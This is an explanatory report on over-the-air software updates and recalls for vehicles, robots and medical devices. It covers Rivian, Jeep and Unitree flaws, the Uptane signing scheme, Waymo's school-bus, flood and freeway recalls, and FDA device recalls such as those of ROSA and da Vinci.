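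This was also a safety problem because drivers used the same system to control the windscreen defroster. Rivian noticed the failure and cancelled the update within two hours, but 1,463 vehicles had already installed it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2024). The company at first expected to make physical repairs, but 404 Media later reported that these were unnecessary. Rivian sent a corrected version over the air on 15 November, and all the vehicles had it by 19 November. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

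An automatic check that the hash of the outgoing package matched the hash of the tested package would probably have prevented this failure. More testing of the correct build would not have, because customers received a different one. Sending the update to 50 vehicles first might also have kept the number affected well below 1,463, provided Rivian waited for their reports before continuing.

The Jeep failure was more dangerous. On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep's maker, FCA US, sent an infotainment update to the Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid. Some owners soon reported that their vehicles had lost power while moving, and others were stranded, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. The new software could interrupt communication between the module that connects the vehicle to outside networks and the processor that controls the hybrid drive.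 The processor could then reset itself and cut power to the wheels without warning.

FCA US opened an investigation on Tuesday 14 October, the same day NHTSA called to report more than 200 complaints. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) lists 24,238 recalled vehicles, and the company knew of no accidents or injuries. While it worked on a final remedy, FCA US stopped the loss of power by updating what the filing calls the "backend policy", apparently a change on the company's own servers. Its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, still included no permanent repair.

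By 15 October the company had found 235 customer, field and service records that might relate to the problem, about one for every hundred recalled vehicles. Some records may describe the same vehicle, and some owners may not have reported anything. But if 1% of vehicles produced a report within five days, a first group of 300 would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one, so a five-day staged rollout would probably have caught the fault.

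Engineers also can't judge an update's danger by the part it is meant to change. Rivian's update was meant to improve locking and fix bugs, according to 404 Media, but it disabled the defroster controls. Jeep's was meant for the infotainment system but cut drive power. Similarly, an update to a robot's map display could slow the messages its safety controller depends on.

### How Uptane limits the damage from a stolen key

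If a maker signs all its software with one key, anyone who steals that key can send software that every machine will accept. Uptane reduces this risk by dividing signing authority between two repositories.

The image repository holds the software the maker has released. Its administrators sign the descriptions of the packages with keys they keep offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. The director repository selects the packages each vehicle should install. It has to respond to vehicles automatically, so most of its keys are online, where an attacker can reach them more easily. A vehicle's main computer accepts a package only if the signed descriptions from both repositories match. Someone who steals the director's online keys can therefore choose only among packages the maker has released.

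That could still cause harm, because two genuine packages may not work together. For instance, a thief might pair a new arm controller with an old policy designed for different commands. Makers can prevent some of these combinations by listing the permitted hardware and release numbers in the descriptions that both repositories sign.

Each repository also has four signing roles:

- Targets signs the names, sizes and hashes of the packages.
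- Snapshot signs a list of which package descriptions belong to the same release.
- Timestamp signs a notice of whether anything new is available. The notice soon expires, so an attacker can't keep hiding a new update by repeating an old notice.
- Root signs the list of public keys for all four roles and can replace stolen ones.

Uptane's guidance suggests requiring signatures from at least 5 of 8 administrators for the Root role, and from 3 of 4 keys for the Targets role in the image repository. If each of those four keys had an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing three or more would be about 1 in 2,000. If the administrators keep all four keys together, a single theft could take them all.

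Recovery is slow even with divided keys. The Root administrators can replace the stolen keys, but the maker can't be sure that a compromised vehicle is accepting its commands. The guidance therefore recommends that the maker also update the affected vehicles by hand, for example at a dealership. A robot maker without local workshops would have to send technicians to every site.

Uptane protects the delivery of software but doesn't establish that the software is safe. If someone inserts malicious code before the maker signs a package, or the maker signs a bad policy, every signature will still be valid.

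### Security flaws in Unitree's robots

Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, had much weaker protection for its updates. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, reports that outsiders could obtain the key material protecting the firmware, the software built into the robots. Someone could therefore alter an update and a robot would still accept it as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree offered as of 26 February 2026, although nobody had publicly documented a way to install altered firmware without the owner's knowledge.

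In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of several Unitree models, and that an infected robot could infect others nearby. They had contacted the company in May, but it stopped replying in July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said publicly that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. *CVE-2025-35027*, from Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE, lists the affected firmware as versions up to 1.4.4 on the G1 and H1 humanoids and up to 1.1.8 on the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots.

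Owners could therefore learn of the flaw from researchers or the press before the company said anything publicly. But Makris said that a British police force testing a Go2 ignored his and Finisterre's attempts to warn it. He also warned that an attacker could secretly stop a robot from installing new firmware, so sending a fix to every robot wouldn't guarantee that infected ones installed it.

On 27 August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed new flaws that let attackers take over the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid, over Bluetooth. Unitree had fixed part of the problem in July by making its cloud service check who owned a robot. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that no firmware version had yet been confirmed to fix the rest.

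Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the attack, which worked on versions up to 1.5.2, but Laflamme hasn't checked the fix himself. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that he praised the company's quick response, a clear improvement on the previous year. It also describes a new database of robot security flaws, in which only 127 of 255 robot-specific entries had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software.

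### Robots that miss updates

Some robots won't receive an update when the maker sends it. They may be in storage, in a mine without a network connection, or in a factory that blocks outside traffic. Recalls similarly miss machines that their owners don't bring in. In one recall that began in January 2025, FCA US had repaired 79,284 of 154,032 vehicles by the second quarter, or about 51%, according to a letter from NHTSA.

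A machine that has been offline for years may also hold out-of-date keys. In Uptane, the old keys sign each new list of keys, so a vehicle can work through the missed lists in order until it reaches the current one. This works only if the maker keeps every list. The maker also has to test updates that skip many software versions. With 13 releases a year, a robot that comes out of storage after two years has missed 26, and its calibration file may be several formats behind.

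Owners may also refuse an update. A factory may have tested its production line with one version and not want to repeat the tests, or an owner may remember an earlier update that went wrong. The fleet then ends up running many versions, which complicates even a simple safety notice.

Universal Robots, for example, warned of a flaw in PolyScope versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 that could let an outside connection move an arm while an operator stood within reach, if someone had opened certain network ports. Version 5.25.1 fixed the flaw, and the company's long-term support versions never had it. An arm still running 5.16 was also unaffected. But if repairing that arm required one of the new e-Series joints, the technician would have to install at least version 5.20, and 5.20 itself had the flaw.

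The operator therefore needs to know what each machine is running. Under Uptane, each onboard computer signs a report of its installed software, and the maker stores these reports in a database. The record should also include models that run outside the machine. Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update* notes that the company can change the cloud models that analyse Spot's inspections without updating the customer's own fleet software. If Spot starts to miss leaking pipes, the version numbers at the site may not help explain why.

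A maker could enforce updates by having a robot stop working if it hasn't contacted the update server for, say, 60 days. That would keep old versions out of use, but it could also disable a hospital's robots during a long network failure. Slowing the robots down, or letting them finish current tasks but not start new ones, would be less disruptive.

### Separating safety fixes from new features

Owners have less reason to refuse an update that only fixes a hazard. If the maker bundles the fix with a new interface and a faster gripping routine, a factory that doesn't want to retest its production line may reject all three. A small fix is also easier to test, and engineers can trace a new fault to it more quickly. The maker can then send the fix to the whole fleet within days and roll out the new features more slowly.

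The main drawback is that the maker has to support several versions at once. If customers run three different feature releases, engineers have to adapt and test each safety fix three times. A maker could limit this work by offering one long-term version that gets only fixes, alongside the main version.

Fixes are harder to separate from new features when the fault is in a learned policy, because retraining the policy to avoid glass doors may also change how it handles boxes. For the owner, such a fix carries many of the same risks as a new feature.

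The effects of a change outside the policy are usually easier to limit. If a robot sometimes hits glass doors, the maker could first have the separate safety controller enforce a lower speed limit near them. The robot would work more slowly for a few weeks, but the maker could use that time to test a retrained policy and release it in stages.

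## Recalls of self-driving software and whether the fixes worked

When a road vehicle has a safety defect, US law requires the maker to fix it, report it to NHTSA, describe the remedy and report on the remedy's progress, even if the remedy is only new software. Waymo filed a software recall in December 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Every affected car already had the corrected software by then, but Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped buses. In November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the correction had worked.

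### Who decides, and what the maker has to file

In most recalls, the maker decides to recall the product. The U.S. Code requires a maker to notify the government and the owners once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety. If the maker doesn't act, the government can order it to.

Under *49 C.F.R. Part 573*, the maker then has five working days to send NHTSA a report. The report identifies the affected products, describes the defect and the remedy, and lists the events that led to the decision. The five days run from the decision, not from the first sign of trouble, so a maker may fix a defect long before reporting it. NHTSA (2025) lists an earlier Waymo recall of 1,212 driving systems whose software could let cars hit chains and gates. Waymo had updated all of them by 26 December 2024 but didn't report the recall until 12 May 2025, 137 days later.

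Under *49 USC 30120*, the maker must remedy a recalled vehicle for free, and can choose to repair it, replace it or refund the purchase price. New software counts as a repair, so the vehicle can stay where it is. A maker normally has to write to every owner as well, but Waymo owns all the cars it recalls, so it has nobody to notify. It still has to send eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter to the company about a later recall.

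These rules cover road vehicles and their equipment, so they don't apply to a warehouse arm or a humanoid.

### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the defect to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then moved off to clear the path while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

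The older feature hadn't caused this behaviour before. Engineers who tested only the new prediction method might have found it more accurate than the old one, and they had no obvious reason to retest a feature they hadn't changed. The fault was a negative flip that appeared only when the two interacted near a stopped bus. School buses pick up and drop off children during only a few hours of the day, so the first cars to receive a release may also meet too few buses to reveal such a fault.

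| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days since first known event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method | |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives it | |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it | 0 |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause | |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule | 38 |
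| 5 November | The hotfix starts to reach cars | 44 |
| 17 November | All affected cars have it | 56 |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall | 71 |

With the hotfix, the car no longer prioritizes getting out of a bus's way over staying still. Delivering the hotfix took 12 days. Finding the cause, preparing a correction and deciding to send it took more than three times as long, so faster delivery would have helped much less than faster diagnosis.

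The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, as expected with shared software. The company knew of no collisions but linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. Before deciding on a recall, the Safety Board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

### Reports from outside the company

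Waymo found the first known event through its own monitoring, but NHTSA learned of the problem from the news. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an inquiry because of an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued down the road.

That incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check the cameras on its buses. The district's bus drivers hadn't reported any violations, and it discovered them only from the video, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district found 19 between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the defect, so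 some of the 19 may have had other causes.

Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), describes one car that passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient.

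Austin ISD also complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the hotfix failed, because it didn't reach the last cars until 17 November. Some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software.

Later violations are harder to dismiss. The district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

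### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements but can't order a recall, is examining one of these later violations. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin on the morning of 12 January met a school bus picking up students on the other side of the road. The car was the first vehicle to stop.

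The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody crashed.

The car waited, requested help and received the wrong answer. This looks different from the defect in the recall, in which the software judged that the car was blocking the bus. Even a hotfix that fully corrected that defect could not have prevented this violation, although a different design might have. For example, Waymo could require the car to stay put whenever its own sensors detect a stop arm, whatever the assistant answers, or require two people to agree before the car passes a possible school bus.

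### NHTSA's inquiry into the remedy

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether Waymo's remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) puts that at almost three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns.

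NHTSA opened the query mainly because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency keeps the total confidential and that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed. The query could still lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall.

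Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week had continued, that district alone would have recorded about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. Receiving no citations when about 30 were expected would be strong evidence of improvement if the district was still reviewing its video and issuing citations as before. But cars may still have passed buses without being cited, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and pursue it.

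NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo told NHTSA that the child had minor injuries. The inquiry concerns whether the car was cautious enough near a school, not whether it stopped for a bus.

### Why "most incidents came after the fix" isn't enough

The rollout of the fix ended eight weeks after the first known event. NHTSA opened the query about 50 weeks later, and perhaps 36 of those were school weeks. If Waymo's cars had kept passing buses at the same weekly rate, 36 of every 44 incidents, or 82%, would have come after the fix.

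A "majority" of incidents coming after the fix could therefore mean that the weekly rate fell by about three quarters, if the share was 51%, or that it roughly quadrupled, if the share was 95%.

The amount of driving changed too. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that the fleet had 2,000 cars and drove about two million miles a week, and the fleet has grown since. If the cars covered by the query drove 50% more per week on average after the fix, and the rate of incidents per mile stayed the same, 87% of the incidents would have happened after the fix.

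The period before the fix may also be much longer than eight weeks. NHTSA asked Waymo for incidents going back three years, and if the agency's count includes events from before the August release, a majority after the fix would be more worrying. But more people were looking for violations after October 2025, which would raise the later count even if the cars drove no differently.

Austin's counts are too small to show whether the hotfix helped. The district counted 19 violations in about 12 weeks up to 14 November, then 5 more by mid-January. Excluding the Thanksgiving and winter holidays, the second period had about six school weeks, so the rate fell from 1.5 a week to about 0.8. But even if the rate had stayed at 1.5, there would have been about a 12% chance of five or fewer violations in those six weeks.

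### The comparison that would settle it

The best measure is the number of times Waymo's cars illegally passed a stopped school bus divided by the number of times they met one. This rate doesn't depend on the size of the fleet or how many weeks school was in session. Engineers would calculate it separately for each software version, using the same cities and the same method of finding violations.

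NHTSA asked Waymo for the necessary data in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December 2025. It requested the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and the exact software version running in each incident. A company that doesn't fully answer such a request can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

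The figures in this table are invented, but they show how the comparison would work.

| Software | Encounters with stopped buses | Illegal passes | Passes per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August release | 100,000 | 10 | 1 |
| August release | 40,000 | 20 | 5 |
| After the hotfix | 400,000 | 40 | 1 |

Two thirds of the 60 passes since the August release came after the hotfix, but the rate fell by 80%. To check that this isn't chance, suppose that *n*₀ encounters came before the hotfix and *n*₁ after it. If the rate hadn't changed, the expected share of passes after the hotfix would be

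*n*₁ / (*n*₀ + *n*₁)

With 40,000 and 400,000 encounters, that share is 91%, or about 55 of the 60 passes. The probability of getting 40 or fewer by chance is less than one in a million.

The first row matters too, because the defect was a regression introduced by the August release. In this example, the hotfix only returned the cars to their earlier performance around school buses, and NHTSA could reasonably decide that 40 illegal passes were still too many.

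The agency would also need to sort the incidents by cause. If no car has moved to get out of a bus's way since the hotfix, the hotfix did what Waymo designed it to do, and the remaining passes have other causes, such as mistakes by remote assistants. The recall might then have been too narrow even though its remedy worked. NHTSA's request is broad enough to reveal this, because the agency defined the system under investigation to include related systems outside the car and asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance.

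### A flooded road in San Antonio

Waymo could correct the school-bus defect in software within weeks. When a correction will take longer, a company can temporarily restrict where or when its machines work.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed but kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, where it remained for days, according to Electrek (2026). Another Waymo car had been in a flood incident in the same city about two weeks earlier.

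Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of the second incident. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the restriction as weather-related controls and map changes that keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding is likely. The company also paused its San Antonio service. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 systems of both hardware generations.

The affected systems dated back to March 2022, so the defect was probably a limitation of the software rather than a regression. Rolling back to an earlier version would not have helped.

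The restriction changed the operating domain but not the driving policy, so Waymo could apply it quickly, without retraining or checking for new regressions. But it works only if Waymo correctly predicts where floods will occur. A burst water main on a dry day would give no warning, and a car that met the water would still slow down but not stop.

The restriction was temporary, and in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Without that requirement, a company might leave a temporary restriction in place for years, or quietly lift it without fixing the cause.

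### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows how hard it is to know when to lift a restriction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five on the same day, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving, improved how its cars received information about planned closures, and then lifted the restriction.

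On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo said its software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 systems. It began installing new software on 16 June, started to reopen freeways on 25 June, and finished the update on 29 June.

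The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce how often its cars encountered closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but three more cars entered a coned-off lane on 9 November.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" after the three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in all five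 areas where it had been using them, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no final remedy for it yet. The second concerned intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

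### When to lift a restriction

Waymo's incident counts are not enough to tell whether the June remedy for construction zones worked. The company reported 13 cars in closed zones over 38 days in April and May, and 11 over 40 days in October and November. The fleet grew in between, and freeway driving was restricted for part of the spring, so the two periods had different amounts of exposure. A fair comparison would divide each count by the number of closed lanes the cars encountered, just as incidents in the other recall should be divided by encounters with stopped buses.

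Counting cars also overstates the number of separate failures, because the cars share a policy. Engineers learn less about how common the problem is from seven cars at one badly marked closure than from seven cars at seven closures, though seven cars at one site put the workers there in more danger.

California could act without a precise rate because construction workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed, and the state can easily reverse a restriction. Deciding that a remedy works takes much stronger evidence. Waymo would need about 109 days of freeway driving without an entry to show, with 95% confidence, that it had cut the rate to less than a tenth of the autumn rate of 11 entries in 40 days. It began reopening freeways in June, nine days after it started installing the new software.

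Waymo couldn't have collected those 109 days in advance, because driverless cars can't produce evidence about freeways while a restriction keeps them off. The company can use simulation and closed tracks, or put trained drivers in the cars to take over if necessary. It could then reopen a few stretches of freeway at a time, starting with those where road authorities share accurate closure plans. A regulator could make each new stretch depend on results from the previous ones.

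### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Waymo's cars have no driver, so a software remedy takes effect as soon as the car installs it. The remedy in Tesla's December 2023 recall also had to change how drivers behaved. The recall covered just over two million vehicles with Autopilot, which a driver has to supervise. NHTSA had investigated crashes in which drivers weren't paying enough attention, and Tesla agreed to release an over-the-air update that added more prominent warnings and more checks on the driver.

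In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query into that remedy. It had learned of crashes in cars that already had the update, and it was concerned that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The following month the agency counted 20 such crashes. Like the count of school-bus incidents, that number means little without the miles driven with Autopilot on before and after the update. The inquiry was still open in the autumn of 2025.

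Tesla's remedy is harder to test fairly than Waymo's. Drivers may pay attention to a new warning for a month and then learn to ignore it, so a comparison covering only the first few weeks could make the remedy look better than it is. Drivers annoyed by the warnings may also use Autopilot less. Crashes with Autopilot on would then fall even if the system were no safer per mile, and some of the risk would move to driving without Autopilot.

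### How many vehicles receive the remedy

Remote recalls reach a much larger share of affected vehicles than workshop recalls. Waymo updated all 3,067 systems in the school-bus recall within 12 days, and every car capable of driverless operation in the construction-zone recall within 13 days. Rivian's 2023 correction took four days. By contrast, FCA US's January 2025 recall was only about half complete by the second quarter. Owners eventually bring in between two thirds and three quarters of recalled cars for repair, according to most federal estimates.

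Waymo can more easily get a fix to every vehicle because it owns its fleet. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is in a similar position. It recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025 because they could cross the centre line near intersections. A company that sells its robots to thousands of customers can't expect a fix to reach as large a share of them, even over a network.

A recall's completion rate measures only the share of cars that received the remedy. A remote remedy that reaches every car but prevents only 60% of the dangerous events removes 60% of the risk. A workshop repair that always works but reaches 70% of the cars removes 70% of the risk, if the unrepaired cars are driven as much as the others. A regulator that looked only at completion rates would wrongly rank the remote remedy higher.

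### Whether "recall" is the right word

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, objected in 2023 that the word "recall" was "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for an over-the-air update. He has a point, since the word ordinarily implies returning a product, and these updates don't require that. Owners who often receive recall notices for updates that have already installed automatically may also start to ignore the notices, including the rare one to stop driving. And a company that finds and fixes its faults quickly may look worse than one that doesn't search for them.

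The legal category of recall is useful, whatever its name, because it obliges a company to state publicly what went wrong, which machines were affected, when it knew and what it changed. Outsiders learned from Waymo's school-bus report that a new prediction method had interacted with an older feature, and other makers of self-driving cars can now test for the same mistake. The report also put on record the date on which Waymo considered the defect corrected, and NHTSA used that date to separate incidents before the remedy from those after it.

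If Waymo had updated its software without a recall, the public could have noticed that its cars were still passing buses in January 2026, but would have had no record that the company believed it had already solved the problem.

NHTSA could answer much of the objection by calling these campaigns "software recalls" in its notices and stating at the top whether the owner has to do anything. Improving the companies' recall reports would matter more. Waymo's report lists 12 citations but not the number of school buses its cars met, so a reader can't calculate a rate. If companies had to include this kind of exposure data when they filed a recall and in their later quarterly reports, anyone could check whether a remedy had worked without waiting for a second investigation.

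## What medical device recalls show about tracing and closing a defect

Waymo could send its school-bus fix to every affected car because it owned them all. A company that sells robots to factories and households has to find the robots and then get their owners to act. Makers of medical devices have the same problem, since hospitals own much of the equipment. Device makers began 3,934 recalls under the FDA's oversight in the five fiscal years to September 2024, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

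### Three classes of recall

A recalled medical device may stay where it is instead of going back to the maker. The federal regulations in eCFR distinguish removing a device from correcting it in place. Correction includes repair, adjustment, relabelling and inspection, so software updates and warning stickers both count.

The FDA classifies each recall by how much harm the device could do. The shares and examples in this table come from GAO.

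| Class | Likely harm | Share of recalls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | 9% | Blood pump catheters that pierced the heart wall |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | 88% | Artificial joints in faulty bags, which could make them wear faster |
| III | Harm unlikely | 3% | Breathing equipment with the wrong expiry date |

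A severity class would help robot owners spot the rare notice that means they should switch the robot off. But in 2024 the FDA took an average of 32 business days to classify a Class I recall, so the maker's first letter has to make the urgency clear.

Device makers found the problem in 96% of the recalls that GAO examined. The FDA can order a recall but hasn't done so since 1992, and it can't force a maker to improve its plan for a voluntary recall. Makers must report, within ten working days, any correction or removal they begin in order to reduce a health risk, according to AHRMM (2021), a hospital supply association.

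### Finding the machines and their owners

A hospital that receives a recall notice has to work out whether it owns any of the affected devices. A unique device identifier helps with this. One part of this code gives the maker and model, and another gives details such as the serial number or production batch. For example, FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TMINI Tracking Arrays (Femur and Tibia)* (2026) identifies two surgical robot parts by their model codes.

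When a fault is in software, a recall needs to identify the software version as well as the model. In November 2025 Intuitive Surgical recalled 12 consoles of its da Vinci 5 surgical robot because information could disappear from an external monitor after a software release. RegDataLab's *Z-1428-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2026) lists the model code and the software version, P1.2.1. A maker of robots with learned policies would also need to record the policy version, since one machine might run more than a hundred policy versions.

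The maker has to notify each customer it supplied directly, under eCFR's *Recall communications*. It may then contact customers again to check that they received the notice and acted on it. FindLaw's *Recall strategy* lists five levels of these effectiveness checks, A to E. The maker contacts every customer at level A, 10% at C, 2% at D and none at E. The FDA sometimes makes its own checks by phone, email or visit.

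Suppose a maker of household robots writes to 5,000 owners, then phones 500 of them to ask whether they saw the letter. If 60 did not, about 600 of the 5,000 probably missed it, give or take 140. The maker can then try another way of reaching those owners. But the calls can reach only people on the maker's list. If an owner has sold the robot, the maker may learn that it was sold but not where it is now.

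### When a recall is over

A recall is complete when the maker has corrected or collected all the devices it could reasonably be expected to. The FDA terminates the recall in a separate step, after it reviews the maker's records and agrees that the maker has made all reasonable efforts.

The FDA aims to terminate a recall within three months of completion. GAO found that the agency had missed this target in 74% of the recalls it terminated. Terminating Class I recalls took an average of 263 business days after completion, or about a year. FDA officials told GAO that they often lacked the staff to read makers' progress reports or check on recalls in person. Makers aren't strictly obliged to send those reports, which eCFR's *Recall status reports* only requests. Newberger, Mullen and Walsh (2025), in *Recalls*, found GAO's conclusions unsurprising.

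Terminating a recall late can itself harm patients. One group GAO interviewed warned that patients might choose a less helpful treatment because a device's recall was still open, even if the maker had already repaired the device.

### A surgical robot that needed a second remedy

ROSA Brain is a robotic arm that positions instruments for neurosurgeons. On 10 September 2019 its maker, Zimmer Biomet, warned hospitals that version 3.0 of the software could drive the arm to the wrong position. FDA (2019) reported five complaints, including one injury, and classified the recall as Class I. According to Zimmer Biomet (2019), the fault occurred after a particular sequence of steps, and users had detected it every time.

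The company first told surgeons how to avoid that sequence and promised each robot a label with the instructions. Its engineers would then visit every site to install version 3.1. According to RegDataLab's *Z-0172-2020 Class I Terminated* (2019), the recall covered 93 robots in six countries, and the FDA terminated it on 2 November 2021, almost 26 months after the first letter.

By then Zimmer Biomet had recalled version 3.1 as well. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall ROSA One 3.1 Brain application* (2021) describes a fault that could send the arm along a wrong trajectory if the robot shut down during a procedure and the user made certain on-screen choices after the restart. The company had received three complaints, and the fault had led to an electrode being placed inaccurately during surgery. The company again sent warning labels and planned site visits, which it expected to finish by May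 2022. In June 2026 the FDA still listed the recall as open.

It isn't clear whether version 3.1 introduced the second fault or inherited it. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0638-2018* (2018) lists the reason for an earlier ROSA recall, from May 2017, as "Robot arm being sent to the wrong position". Zimmer Biomet recalled the robot three times in less than five years because the arm could go to the wrong place.

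The FDA terminated the 2019 recall 41 days after a recall of its remedy, version 3.1, began. This was consistent with FDA rules, because termination concerns whether the maker carried out its plan, which was to install that version. But a hospital that looked up only the 2019 recall could have concluded that the arm was now safe.

The serial numbers would also have made this history hard to follow. RecallCheck's *ROSA Brain 3.0 Application-Brain* (2020), which covers a separate recall over how the robot displayed brain scans, lists one robot as both BR18098 and BS18998. The first appears in the 2019 recall and the second in the 2021 recall. If the other numbers changed in the same way, 88 of the 92 different serial numbers in the 2019 recall have a counterpart in the 2021 one. Someone who searched for a robot's old number would have missed its second Class I recall.

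RegDataLab's copy of the 2019 list also contains BR16012 twice and omits BR16013, although the apparent successor of BR16013 is in the 2021 list. If the maker's original list had the same mistake, the owner of BR16013 might have thought its robot wasn't affected. A robot should keep one serial number through every upgrade and repair, and the maker should generate recall lists from its database instead of typing them.

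Two recent da Vinci recalls involved software and hardware that no longer matched. In November 2025 Intuitive recalled 219 robots because a software error had left faulty instrument arms in use and could let bent or misaligned screws in the arms go undetected, according to Areazine's *Intuitive Surgical Recalls da Vinci X, Xi, and 5 Surgical Systems*. The next month Intuitive recalled 47 displays that had left the factory with outdated firmware. RegDataLab's *Z-1355-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2026) warns that both displays in a console could go blank while the instruments stayed active. A warehouse robot could have a similar problem if a technician fits a camera whose firmware is out of date after two years in a storeroom.

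### How often makers recall AI devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI-enabled devices. They linked 60 of the devices to 182 recall events. Of those events, 43.4% occurred within a year of the device's clearance, and 59.3% were unresolved at the end of the study.

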